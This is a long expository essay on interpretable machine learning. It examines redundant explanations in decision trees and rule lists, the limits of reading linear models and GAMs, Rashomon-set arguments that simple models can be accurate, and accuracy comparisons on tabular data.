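Neither standard value function, interventional or conditional, is right for questions about cause and effect. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, consider a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. More education leads to greater seniority. The interventional function ignores this effect because it sets education and draws seniority from the whole population. The conditional function includes the effect, but it also treats education as evidence about age, even though giving people a degree does not change their age.

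A causal version called do-SHAP estimates what someone's salary would be if their education were different, so seniority adjusts and age stays the same. Parafita and colleagues make it easier to compute by training one causal model that can estimate the value of every set of features. The user has to supply a diagram of which features affect which, and an incorrect diagram can produce incorrect attributions. An expert can probably draw this diagram for a model with four variables, but it is much less likely that anyone could draw one for a credit model with hundreds of inputs.

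*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and proposes a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report with their attributions. For the loan applicant, "the late payment added 2.5 points" is incomplete without saying that the comparison is with the average applicant, that the attribution is for the score rather than the decision, and that clearing the late payment would lower the score by 6.

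## The reply that interpretable models also need explaining

Rudin regards an interpretable model as its own explanation, so anyone who wants to know why it made a prediction can read it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), logicians who also criticize SHAP, reply in *No silver bullet* that people who read a decision tree or rule list this way often get a longer explanation than they need, and sometimes a wrong one. They conclude that a program should compute the explanations of simple models too.

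### Two questions about a prediction

Abductive explanations, which these critics also use to judge SHAP, answer the question "why this prediction?" Formally, a set of features X is sufficient for the prediction c that a model f makes for an input v if

f(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in X

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features with none superfluous. A contrastive explanation shows why the model did not make a different prediction. It is a set of features, again with none superfluous, whose values one can change to get a different prediction while leaving all other features the same.

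Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 5 on the loan-risk formula, which means only applicants with both a late payment and high debt. The abductive explanation for such a refusal is the two marks together. There are two contrastive explanations, the late payment alone and the high debt alone, because clearing either one would change the decision. For an applicant with neither mark, the absence of either one is enough to guarantee the loan, so each absence is an abductive explanation. The only contrastive explanation is both features together, because both would have to change for the loan to be refused. In general, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same prediction, so a program that has found all the explanations of one kind can work out the other kind.

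Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use these definitions to test whether a model is comprehensible. A model passes if a person can find an abductive explanation by reading the model, without a computer. The explanation must be correct and include no unnecessary features.

### A tic-tac-toe tree

Their main example is a tree that predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. It came from OSDT, a program that Rudin helped develop to find the best possible small trees. Each feature is 1 if X holds a certain square and 0 otherwise. The squares are the center (x1), top left (x2), bottom right (x3), bottom left (x4) and top right (x5). The tree has eight paths:

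| Path | Prediction |
|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 |

The input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) follows the seventh path, so a person who reads the explanation off the tree will list all five features. But x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 are enough to guarantee the prediction, so the other three features are redundant. If X also held the center, the tree would predict 1 immediately. If X held the top left but not the center, the tree would test x4, and both branches would lead to 1 because x5 is 1. If X held neither, x3 = 1 would lead to another test of x4, with the same result. Neither x3 nor x5 can be left out, because changing either to 0 changes the prediction.

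Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say it "seems apparent" that most people would not find the shorter explanation by looking at the tree, but they did not test this.

Redundant features can also mislead. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, examine a published tree that predicts rearrest. For a 20-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes, the path through the tree includes all three facts. But the tree makes the same prediction for anyone aged 25 or under with two prior offenses, with or without juvenile crimes. A defendant who read the path might conclude that a clean juvenile record had counted against them.

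Even tiny decision trees can contain redundant tests. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports a textbook example with two features and three paths, one of which includes such a test.

A better tree is not always available. If a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten marks, a tree for this policy has to check the marks in some order. The path for an applicant who has only the last mark then contains all ten features, even though that mark alone guarantees the refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, a path can contain all of them when one is enough to guarantee the outcome, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy.

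### When the rule that applied is not the reason

With a rule list, the obvious explanation may be false. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this example, with six features that are each 0 or 1:

1. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, predict 0.
5. Otherwise, if x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, predict 1.
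6. Otherwise, if x6 = 1, predict 0.
7. Otherwise, predict 1.

For the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), the second rule is the first that applies, and the prediction is 0. The fact that x2, x4 and x6 are all 1 does not fully explain this prediction, because it does not guarantee it. If x1 and x3 were also 1, the first rule would apply and the prediction would be 1.

One correct explanation is x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1. When x3 = 0, the first and third rules cannot apply, and either the second or the fourth must. The explanation leaves out x2, which the second rule uses, and includes a feature that rule does not use. To find this explanation, the reader has to check the rules after the one that applied as well as those before it.

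A careful reader would not make the first mistake, because "otherwise" at the start of the second rule means that the first rule did not apply. The second rule and that fact together are a true account of the prediction, but turning this account into a short list of features takes more work.

### How hard it is to explain a simple model

A program can explain a tree quickly. To find the contrastive explanations, it compares the input with every path that leads to a different prediction and notes which features would have to change. In the tic-tac-toe tree, three paths lead to 0. The input above would follow one of them if we changed both x2 and x5, only x3, or only x5. The program discards the first set because changing x5 alone is enough, which leaves x3 and x5 as the two contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation must share a feature with each of them, so it must contain both.

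The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think the work is too much for an average person. Their view is doubtful for a tree with eight paths, where the work takes three comparisons, but reasonable for a tree with hundreds of paths.

Rule lists are harder to explain. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that finding even one abductive explanation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. *No silver bullet* adds that deciding whether any change to the input would change the prediction is NP-complete. A proposed change is easy to check by running the list on the new input, but there may be no quick way to find one that works.

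The proof uses the satisfiability problem, in which one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula is true. One can turn a formula into a rule list by writing a rule for each clause that predicts 0 if the clause is false, and a final rule that predicts 1. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", the list is:

1. If a = 0 and b = 0, predict 0.
2. Otherwise, if a = 1 and b = 0, predict 0.
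3. Otherwise, predict 1.

The input a = 0, b = 0 gets a prediction of 0. Changing that prediction requires finding values that make every clause true, such as b = 1. A fast method for changing the predictions of any rule list would therefore also solve any satisfiability problem quickly, which computer scientists have tried to do for decades without success.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev infer from the theorem that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer "why not?" questions about rule lists. This doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns only the worst cases as lists grow and doesn't apply to a list of three rules. The lists that people train also seem much easier than the worst cases, because satisfiability solvers can explain them almost instantly.

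### Redundancy in trained models

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured redundancy in models trained on public datasets. They trained trees with a commercial program, Interpretable AI, at depths of 6 and 8, and with an older one called ITI. They trained rule lists with a well-known program called CN2. For each input, they first constructed the explanation that a person might get by reading the model. For a tree, this was the set of features in the path. For a rule list, it was the features in the rule that applied, plus one feature from each earlier rule to show why that rule did not apply. A program then removed features until it reached an abductive explanation. They defined redundancy as

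100% · (features before − features after) / features before

The tic-tac-toe input scores 100% · (5 − 2)/5 = 60%.

For many datasets, at least some of the explanations had no redundancy, but for some inputs 80 percent or more of the features were redundant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also averaged the redundancy over all the inputs in each dataset. In the worst dataset for each type of model, the average was about 50 percent for the rule lists, about 60 percent for the Interpretable AI trees, and higher still for the ITI trees. Each check took a small fraction of a second.

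They also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. In one of these paths, at least 10 tests were redundant. A doctor would probably find an explanation without them easier to use, but the experiments measured only the length of explanations, not whether people understood them.

### Is a redundant explanation a bad one?

A tree path with redundant features is still true because, as Izza and colleagues note, the conditions along any path are sufficient for its prediction. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations can be false without the user knowing it, and a path can't be false in that way. The defendant who blames a clean juvenile record has drawn a wrong conclusion from a correct statement, and can correct that conclusion by looking at the rest of the tree.

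People may also want a readable model for reasons other than short explanations. An abductive explanation of the tic-tac-toe prediction does not mention that holding the center would have been enough by itself. Someone looking for faults needs to know how the model treats other inputs, like the doctors who found the asthma effect in the pneumonia model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that there are other good reasons to use interpretable models. Their experiments cover only trees and rule lists, not scoring systems or GAMs.

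The CORELS list that Rudin uses as an example does fairly well on their test. All three of its rules predict arrest, so any rule that applies is sufficient for that prediction. Explaining a prediction of no arrest is slightly harder. For a 40-year-old woman with one prior offense, a reader checking why each rule failed might list her sex, age and record. Her sex and record are enough, because the first rule covers only men and the other two require at least two prior offenses. Her age is therefore redundant, which a person can work out in a minute.

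The speed and accuracy of the programs also count in favor of simple models. An abductive explanation of a tree comes from a separate procedure after training, so it is post-hoc, but it is provably correct. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves cite the ease of computing such explanations as a reason to use interpretable models. Their argument therefore does little to defend explaining a black box with an approximation, which is the practice Rudin attacks. It does count against the idea that a readable model makes explanation software unnecessary.

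### Trees rewritten as formulas

Rudin's group has since accepted much of the point about redundancy. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, observe that different trees can make identical predictions while testing the features in different orders. A path through a tree therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice by the program that built it. On the COMPAS data, they collected all the trees of depth 3 or less that were nearly as good as the best one. After they removed trees with pointless final splits, an average of 3,913 remained, but these represented only 2,135 different ways of assigning predictions to inputs.

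Their solution is to convert the tree into a short logical formula, a list of alternatives that are each sufficient for the prediction and contain no redundant features. Applied to the tic-tac-toe tree, this gives a prediction of 1 if X holds any of the following:

- the center
- the top left and bottom left
- the top left and top right
- the bottom right and bottom left
- the bottom right and top right

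The abductive explanation that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev thought most people would miss is now the last item on the list. The formula makes exactly the same predictions as the tree, which suggests that the trouble in their example comes more from the tree's layout than from the complexity of what it computes.

The formula also helps when data are missing. If nobody recorded who held the center, a person following the tree could not get past the first test, but the bottom right and top right squares would still determine the prediction. McTavish and colleagues deleted half the feature values at random from four datasets. Without guessing any missing values, they could make 2.4 to 3.9 times as many predictions with the formulas as by following the paths of the same trees.

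Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object to the method but not its purpose. They prove that for some trees, the standard procedure for shortening the formula takes exponential time and memory. Their own algorithms handle missing values, remove redundant features and detect equivalent trees in polynomial time, without computing the shortest formula. McTavish and colleagues had claimed efficiency only for trees with few leaves, the trees people are most likely to read, and for those the two groups disagree mainly about software.

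### What reading a model leaves out

Leblanc and Germain (2024) argue in *Interpretability in Machine Learning* that interpretability and explanation provide different information. They reject the common beliefs that an interpretable model has less need of explanation and that an explained model has less need to be interpretable. A reader can see an interpretable model's form, but not necessarily which training examples influenced it most, how small a change would reverse a prediction, or how important each feature is relative to the others.

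Some of this information depends on data that the model does not contain. In the loan-risk formula, the average effect of a late payment is 4 points if half the applicants have high debt, but only 2.4 if a tenth of them do. Nobody could tell these cases apart by reading the formula. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) makes a similar point with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line.

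Leblanc also argues that explanations work better when the model is interpretable. A user can check the explanation against the model instead of trusting it. If an explanation shows only which features mattered, the user can look at the model to see how it used them. Explaining a simple model also requires less simplification, so Leblanc expects the explanation to be "less wrong". That is too pessimistic for trees and rule lists, because their abductive explanations are entirely correct.

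These are position papers without experiments of their own. Leblanc cites a study in which feature-ranking methods disagreed less when models had fewer features, but having few features is only one part of being interpretable. Rudin could accept most of the argument, because she objects to explanation as a substitute for a readable model, and the benefits Leblanc describes depend on having such a model.

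## The claim that simple models are less transparent than they look

Redundant tests in a decision tree are one way that a simple model can mislead its readers. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton raised a more general doubt in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not, because people who make it seldom say what they mean by "interpretable". He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

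- Simulatability: a person can work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure and can, for example, prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Researchers still use these terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

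Linear models are more algorithmically transparent than deep networks, since nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. Whether a model is simulatable or decomposable depends more on the particular model than on its type.

### Size

A decision tree with 20 tests on every path has about a million leaves. A person can check one prediction by making 20 comparisons but can't take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A linear model with 5,000 features is large and also needs a lot of work for each prediction. It takes 5,000 multiplications, far more than the small law-school network of Wachter and colleagues, which had hundreds of weights.

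A linear model may not be decomposable either. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, whereas a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made features to perform comparably. A weight means little to someone who cannot tell what its feature measures. Lipton cites his own work on medical records, in which linear models came close to a neural network's accuracy only when they were no longer decomposable.

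A small enough network can be both simulatable and decomposable. This one computes the loan-risk score with three internal units:

h1 = max(0, x1)

h2 = max(0, x2)

h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

score = 2·h1 + 3·h2 + 4·h3

The first two units copy the features, and the third is 1 only if the applicant has both marks. Training rarely produces units this easy to interpret, but the example shows that a neural network is not necessarily opaque.

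How transparent a model is also depends on what its reader knows. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) accepts that the weights of a linear model describe it completely and faithfully, but notes that some models a practitioner finds easy to understand are almost black boxes to other people.

Rudin can accept all of this, since she describes interpretability as a spectrum and favors sparse models. A person can easily simulate a scoring system with five items, and she would not recommend a linear model with 5,000 features just because it is linear. She adds that sparsity is useful in some fields and not in others.

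### Correlated features

Even a model with two features can be hard to interpret. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal for everyone in the data. These three models then make identical predictions:

- 10·x1
- 5·x1 + 5·x2
- 100·x1 − 90·x2

In the first model, x2 has no effect. In the second, it matters as much as x1, and in the third it greatly lowers the score. No accuracy test on these data can show which model is right. Their scores would differ only for a kind of person not in the data, such as one with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, who would score 10, 5 or 100 depending on the model. Someone who reads one of the formulas knows exactly what score that model would give such a person, but not whether x2 matters in the world.

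Features that are almost equal cause nearly the same trouble. One can rewrite any linear model with two features as

w1·x1 + w2·x2 = (w1 + w2)·(x1 + x2)/2 + (w1 − w2)·(x1 − x2)/2

If x1 − x2 is always close to zero, the difference between the weights hardly affects the predictions. The data then determine the sum of the weights well but not the difference, so one weight can come out much too high and the other much too low. For two features on the same scale, a correlation of 0.99 multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.

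Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, examine this problem in physics, where researchers use a model's weights to learn which quantities matter. They set two conditions for interpreting a weight. The weight should stay about the same when researchers retrain the model on another sample from the same source, and physically similar features should have weights with the same sign and similar sizes.

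One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features. Eighty of these are ten statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties, such as atomic mass and density. Many of the statistics are strongly correlated, so ordinary linear regression can fail both conditions. Its weights can change greatly from sample to sample and have opposite signs for similar features, even when the model predicts new cases well.

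A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. In the example with identical features, it would give the two features equal weights, because 5² + 5² is less than 10² + 0². This makes the weights more stable, but the division of credit comes from the penalty rather than the data. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change considerably with the strength of the penalty while the predictions barely change.

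People usually read a weight as the effect of raising one feature by one unit while the others stay constant. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) points out that this reading may be correct only if the features are independent. If two features always rise together, the data contain no cases where only one rose.

Leaving out a correlated feature can reverse the sign of a weight. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. People with these traits may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch the flu, so without those features the weight on vaccination partly reflects vulnerability to flu.

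GAMs have the same problem, because a curve for one feature can often replace a curve for another with little change in error. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features, one of which was nearly the square of a fourth. They then trained neural additive models, which are GAMs whose curves are neural networks. The typical error was 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 when the fourth feature replaced one of them. That difference was about as large as the variation between training runs, so an analyst with real data could easily have picked the wrong set.

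### GAMs with interactions

Correlated features leave several models to choose from. Once a GAM includes interactions, even a single model can have several readings. The loan-risk score is the same function in all four of these forms:

| Form | Separate effect of a late payment |
|---|---|
| 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2 | 2 |
| −1 + 4·x1 + 5·x2 + 4·(x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5) | 4 |
| −4 + 6·x1 + 7·x2 + 4·(x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1) | 6 |
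| −1.5 + 4·(x1 + 0.75)·(x2 + 0.5) | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the separate effects could conclude that a late payment adds 2, 4 or 6 points, or nothing. The effect is 2 points for applicants without high debt, and the average over all applicants is 4.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for choosing one form of a model. It uses the functional ANOVA, a statistical method that puts as much of the model as possible into the separate effects and leaves in the interaction only what no single feature can explain. This requires the interaction to average zero for every value of each feature.

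Their algorithm moves these averages out of the interaction one feature at a time. In the original formula, the interaction is worth 4 points to applicants with both marks and 0 to everyone else:

1. Among applicants with a late payment, half have high debt, so the interaction averages 2. The algorithm moves these 2 points to the separate effect of a late payment, which rises from 2 to 4. For these applicants, the interaction is now 2 with high debt and −2 without it.
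2. Averaged over late payments, the interaction is now 1 for applicants with high debt and −1 for the rest. The algorithm moves these amounts to the separate effect of debt, which rises from 3 to 5.
3. What remains is 1 for applicants with both marks or neither, and −1 for those with exactly one. All the averages are zero, so the algorithm stops.

The result is the second form in the table. The predictions have not changed, and the separate effects now match the best linear surrogate, 4·x1 + 5·x2 − 1.

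Lengerich and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a model of California house prices. The model's heatmap for latitude and longitude seemed to show that the most expensive real estate was in the Pacific Ocean. The error disappeared once the algorithm separated out the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

Some training programs reduce the problem by fitting the separate curves before the interactions. But when Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to a model of intensive-care deaths trained this way, it significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement.

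The functional ANOVA gives a unique answer only for a given population, because the average effect of a late payment changes with the share of applicants who have high debt. In models trained to imitate COMPAS, the strength of the separate effects varied considerably with the assumed distribution. Even for a given population, the answer is not unique when one feature is an exact copy of another.

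### Different curves with the same accuracy

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested how much a GAM's curves depend on the program that trains it. They used ten datasets, six of them medical, and left out interactions, so interactions can't explain the differences they found. One program used splines, which make smooth curves. Another, FLAM, tended to produce flat curves with occasional jumps. Two others, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) and a version of XGBoost, built each curve from many small decision trees.

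The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. These four programs averaged between 86.4 and 86.6 percent over the ten datasets.

The spline model, a sparse version of EBM, and FLAM had AUCs between 74.2 and 74.5 percent on the Broward County records, so accuracy gave an auditor little reason to prefer any of them. Their curves differed much more. The spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while the sparse EBM showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but FLAM's curve was flat.

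Sparsity can hide the effect of race. At each step, the sparse version of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits whichever feature reduces the error most, so stronger features that correlate with race can absorb the effect of race. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the data contain no racial bias. Chang and colleagues prefer the standard EBM for detecting such bias because it fits the features in turn and spreads the effects among more of them.

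They also found that sparse models can be less accurate for small groups. On census income data, the sparse version's prediction loss, a measure of error, was 5 percent higher than the standard version's overall but 19 percent higher for the smallest racial category, which had 271 people. The results for Broward County are less convincing. The loss was 6 percent higher for Asian defendants and 2 percent lower for Native Americans, but those groups had only 31 and 11 people.

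A sparse model is easier to read, but its readers learn less about the features it omits. This is a problem for the reply that sparsity keeps models readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, lists making GAMs sparser as a goal, whereas Chang and colleagues want future GAMs to use more features.

The choice of program also affects which faults people can find. In one set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the patients recorded at 332 had an unusually low risk of death. EBM and FLAM showed a sharp dip in risk at 332, which could alert a doctor to the problem. The spline curve could not bend that sharply and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

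Tree-based models can show jumps where the true relationship is smooth. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial data from a smooth curve, EBM and XGBoost produced a jump at a blood pressure of 225. A doctor who sees such a jump therefore has to consider whether it comes from the patient data or the model.

Chang and colleagues recommend the tree-based programs overall. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop EBM, but XGBoost recovered the true curves more accurately than EBM in their simulations, and the two almost tied in the final ranking.

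### Checking a claim of interpretability

Jacovi and Goldberg warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They want such models tested for faithfulness in the same way as post-hoc explanations. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that gives each word a weight. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation of the network's answer, but others questioned whether they were faithful. According to Madsen and colleagues, later papers reached contradictory conclusions.

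Madsen and colleagues add that "white-box" often describes only part of a model. Some networks answer a question about a text by first writing a short program, such as one that finds certain numbers, filters them and picks the largest. People can read the program, but they may not understand how the network came to write it.

The warning applies less to a scoring system, where the formula on the page produces the score. But reading individual parts of a simple model can still fail a test that researchers use against post-hoc methods, which counts a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that always make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the test without necessarily endorsing the assumption behind it. Reading a late payment's effect from the loan-risk formula fails because versions of the formula that make the same predictions can give 2, 4, 6 or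 0. Adding up the whole formula passes, as does the functional ANOVA once the population is fixed.

### A difference of degree

These arguments make it hard to draw a sharp line between interpretable models and black boxes. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) note that any function can be written as a GAM if its terms can combine any number of features. Researchers often call a GAM a glass box if its terms combine at most two or three. Grote points out that many models proposed for medicine combine deep networks with more readable parts, and he doubts that a clear boundary separates built-in explanations from those added later.

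But a difference of degree can be very large. A person can check the loan-risk formula in a minute, which no one can do for a network with millions of weights. Of the three problems, only size can make a supposedly simple model harder to read than a neural network, and a developer can avoid it by choosing a smaller model.

The other two problems give no reason to prefer a black box. A neural network trained on data where x1 always equals x2 also has to rely on one feature or both, and its users cannot tell which by reading it. Interactions are also harder to separate in a network, because the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of features they can combine. The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues can separate them quickly in a GAM with pairwise terms.

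Lipton concludes that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep networks, a more moderate position than the claim that simple models are no better. He wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in what sense. He is also wary of post-hoc explanations, because developers could optimize them to be plausible but misleading.

Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. An auditor who saw both the spline model and the sparse EBM for Broward County would at least know that the effect of race was in doubt. This works best with readable models, because the auditor can compare their curves directly. With several black boxes, the auditor would need a post-hoc explanation of each, and differences between the explanations could come from the models or the explanation method.

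## Can an interpretable model replace the black box without losing accuracy?

Critics who want to abandon black boxes assume that a good replacement exists. If an interpretable model predicts just as well, a hospital or lender has little reason to rely on an approximate explanation of a black box. If it predicts worse, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. Rudin considers it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of ages, incomes and test results.

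### The rule list and the power grid

Rudin's best-known evidence is the CORELS list of three rules for predicting rearrest. On the Broward County records, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS. The list is also free, while COMPAS requires a software license.

The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin considers it secret rather than complicated. The result shows that courts gain no accuracy from this secret formula, but not that three rules can match the best complex model. To support the broader claim, Rudin cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. She also reports no difference in performance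 between interpretable models and explained black boxes on data from FICO's loan competition, where her team's additive model won a prize.

Her other main case comes from New York City's power grid. In 2007, she began working on predicting manhole fires and explosions, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the late nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she recalls that boosting and support vector machines, two more complex methods, brought no improvement over logistic regression. The larger gains came when power engineers' comments on the logistic regression models helped her team correct the data and refine the problem.

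In this case, interpretability improved accuracy. Post-hoc explanations can improve accuracy too. For example, online workers improved a newsgroup classifier by reading LIME's explanations and marking words for deletion.

### Why a good simple model may exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief, because a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

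Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this argument precise. They define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a class that satisfy

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error one is willing to accept. If L is the share of cases a model misclassifies and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

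An example shows why the ratio matters. A small class of models is formed by drawing at random from a complex class of 100,000. If 1 percent of the complex models are nearly optimal, 526 draws are enough for a 99 percent chance that the small class does nearly as well as the large one, apart from sampling error. If only 0.1 percent are nearly optimal, 5,156 draws are needed.

Semenova and her coauthors acknowledge that real scoring systems and decision trees are not random draws from a larger class. Their more realistic theorem requires every complex model to have a simple model close to it, and the loss to be smooth, so that models close to each other have similar errors. The first condition is plausible for a curve relating age to risk, which a few steps can approximate. It is much less plausible for a network that recognizes dogs from pixels, since no scoring system computes anything similar.

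Nobody can check the theory's main assumption directly, because it concerns errors on the whole population, not just the available data. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking instead whether several different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

### The role of noise

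Rashomon sets are often large in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to noisy outcomes, meaning that two people with identical records can turn out differently. They describe a path with four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance reverses a fifth of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26 percent of the time and the variance rises to 0.19.
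2. The higher variance makes error on the training data a worse guide to error on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on held-back data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly optimal.

They proved the first step for several kinds of noise and the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also observed the fourth on 19 datasets. To test the third, they added noise to real data and found that cross-validation, which tests models on held-back cases, then selected shallower trees.

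The loan-risk formula shows how noise can make a model of the wrong form predict better than one of the right form. Suppose the lender wants to predict each applicant's loss, which equals the score plus random noise with a variance of 100. A model with the interaction has four numbers to estimate from past applicants, and a linear model has three. If there are n past applicants, spread evenly over the four combinations of marks, each estimated number adds 100/n to the expected squared error. The linear model's error includes an additional 1, because even the best linear formula is off by one point for everyone.

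| Past applicants | Expected squared error with the interaction | Expected squared error of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 110 | 108.5 |
| 400 | 101 | 101.75 |

With 40 applicants, the linear model predicts better than a model with the correct form. With 400, the correct form predicts better, but by less than 1 percent. Without noise, the lender could work out the exact formula from four applicants, one for each combination, and the linear model would be clearly worse.

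Simple methods can also do well on data with little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that almost any method performs well on MNIST, a low-noise collection of handwritten digits.

### What the argument leaves open

The theorems concern whether a good simple model exists, but finding one can be computationally hard. Rudin replies that computers and algorithms have improved greatly since Breiman's time. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but he was judging trees from CART, a 1984 program that uses rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall. CORELS found the optimal rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute, and newer programs can list every good sparse tree for some datasets.

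In these theorems, "simple" refers to a smaller or less flexible class of functions. A person may still be unable to understand a function from that class.

Another limitation is that membership in the Rashomon set depends on the best model available, so models that are nearly optimal now would no longer be if a new method had much lower error. The third step on the path from noise to simplicity is not inevitable either. An analyst who sees overfitting can switch to a simpler model, but can also average many complex ones, as random forests do, or use a network already trained on other tables.

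### Comparisons on tabular data

For years, the strongest competitors to GAMs on tabular data were boosted trees, and the gap in accuracy between the two is often tiny. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared six methods on 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows each method's average AUC and the number of parts a reviewer would have to inspect, such as the leaves of a tree, the cells of an EBM's lookup tables or the terms of a rule model.

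| Method | Type | AUC | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | GAM with pairwise terms | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Sparse rule model | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Sparse rule model | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Sparse rule model | 0.898 | 134 |

The EBM matched the boosted trees but had more parts than XGBoost. People can read those parts as curves and heatmaps, so the model is easier to understand than the count suggests. The three compact models, two of which are Krishnamoorthy's own, scored about one point lower in AUC. On these datasets, the loss came from making the models compact rather than making them additive.

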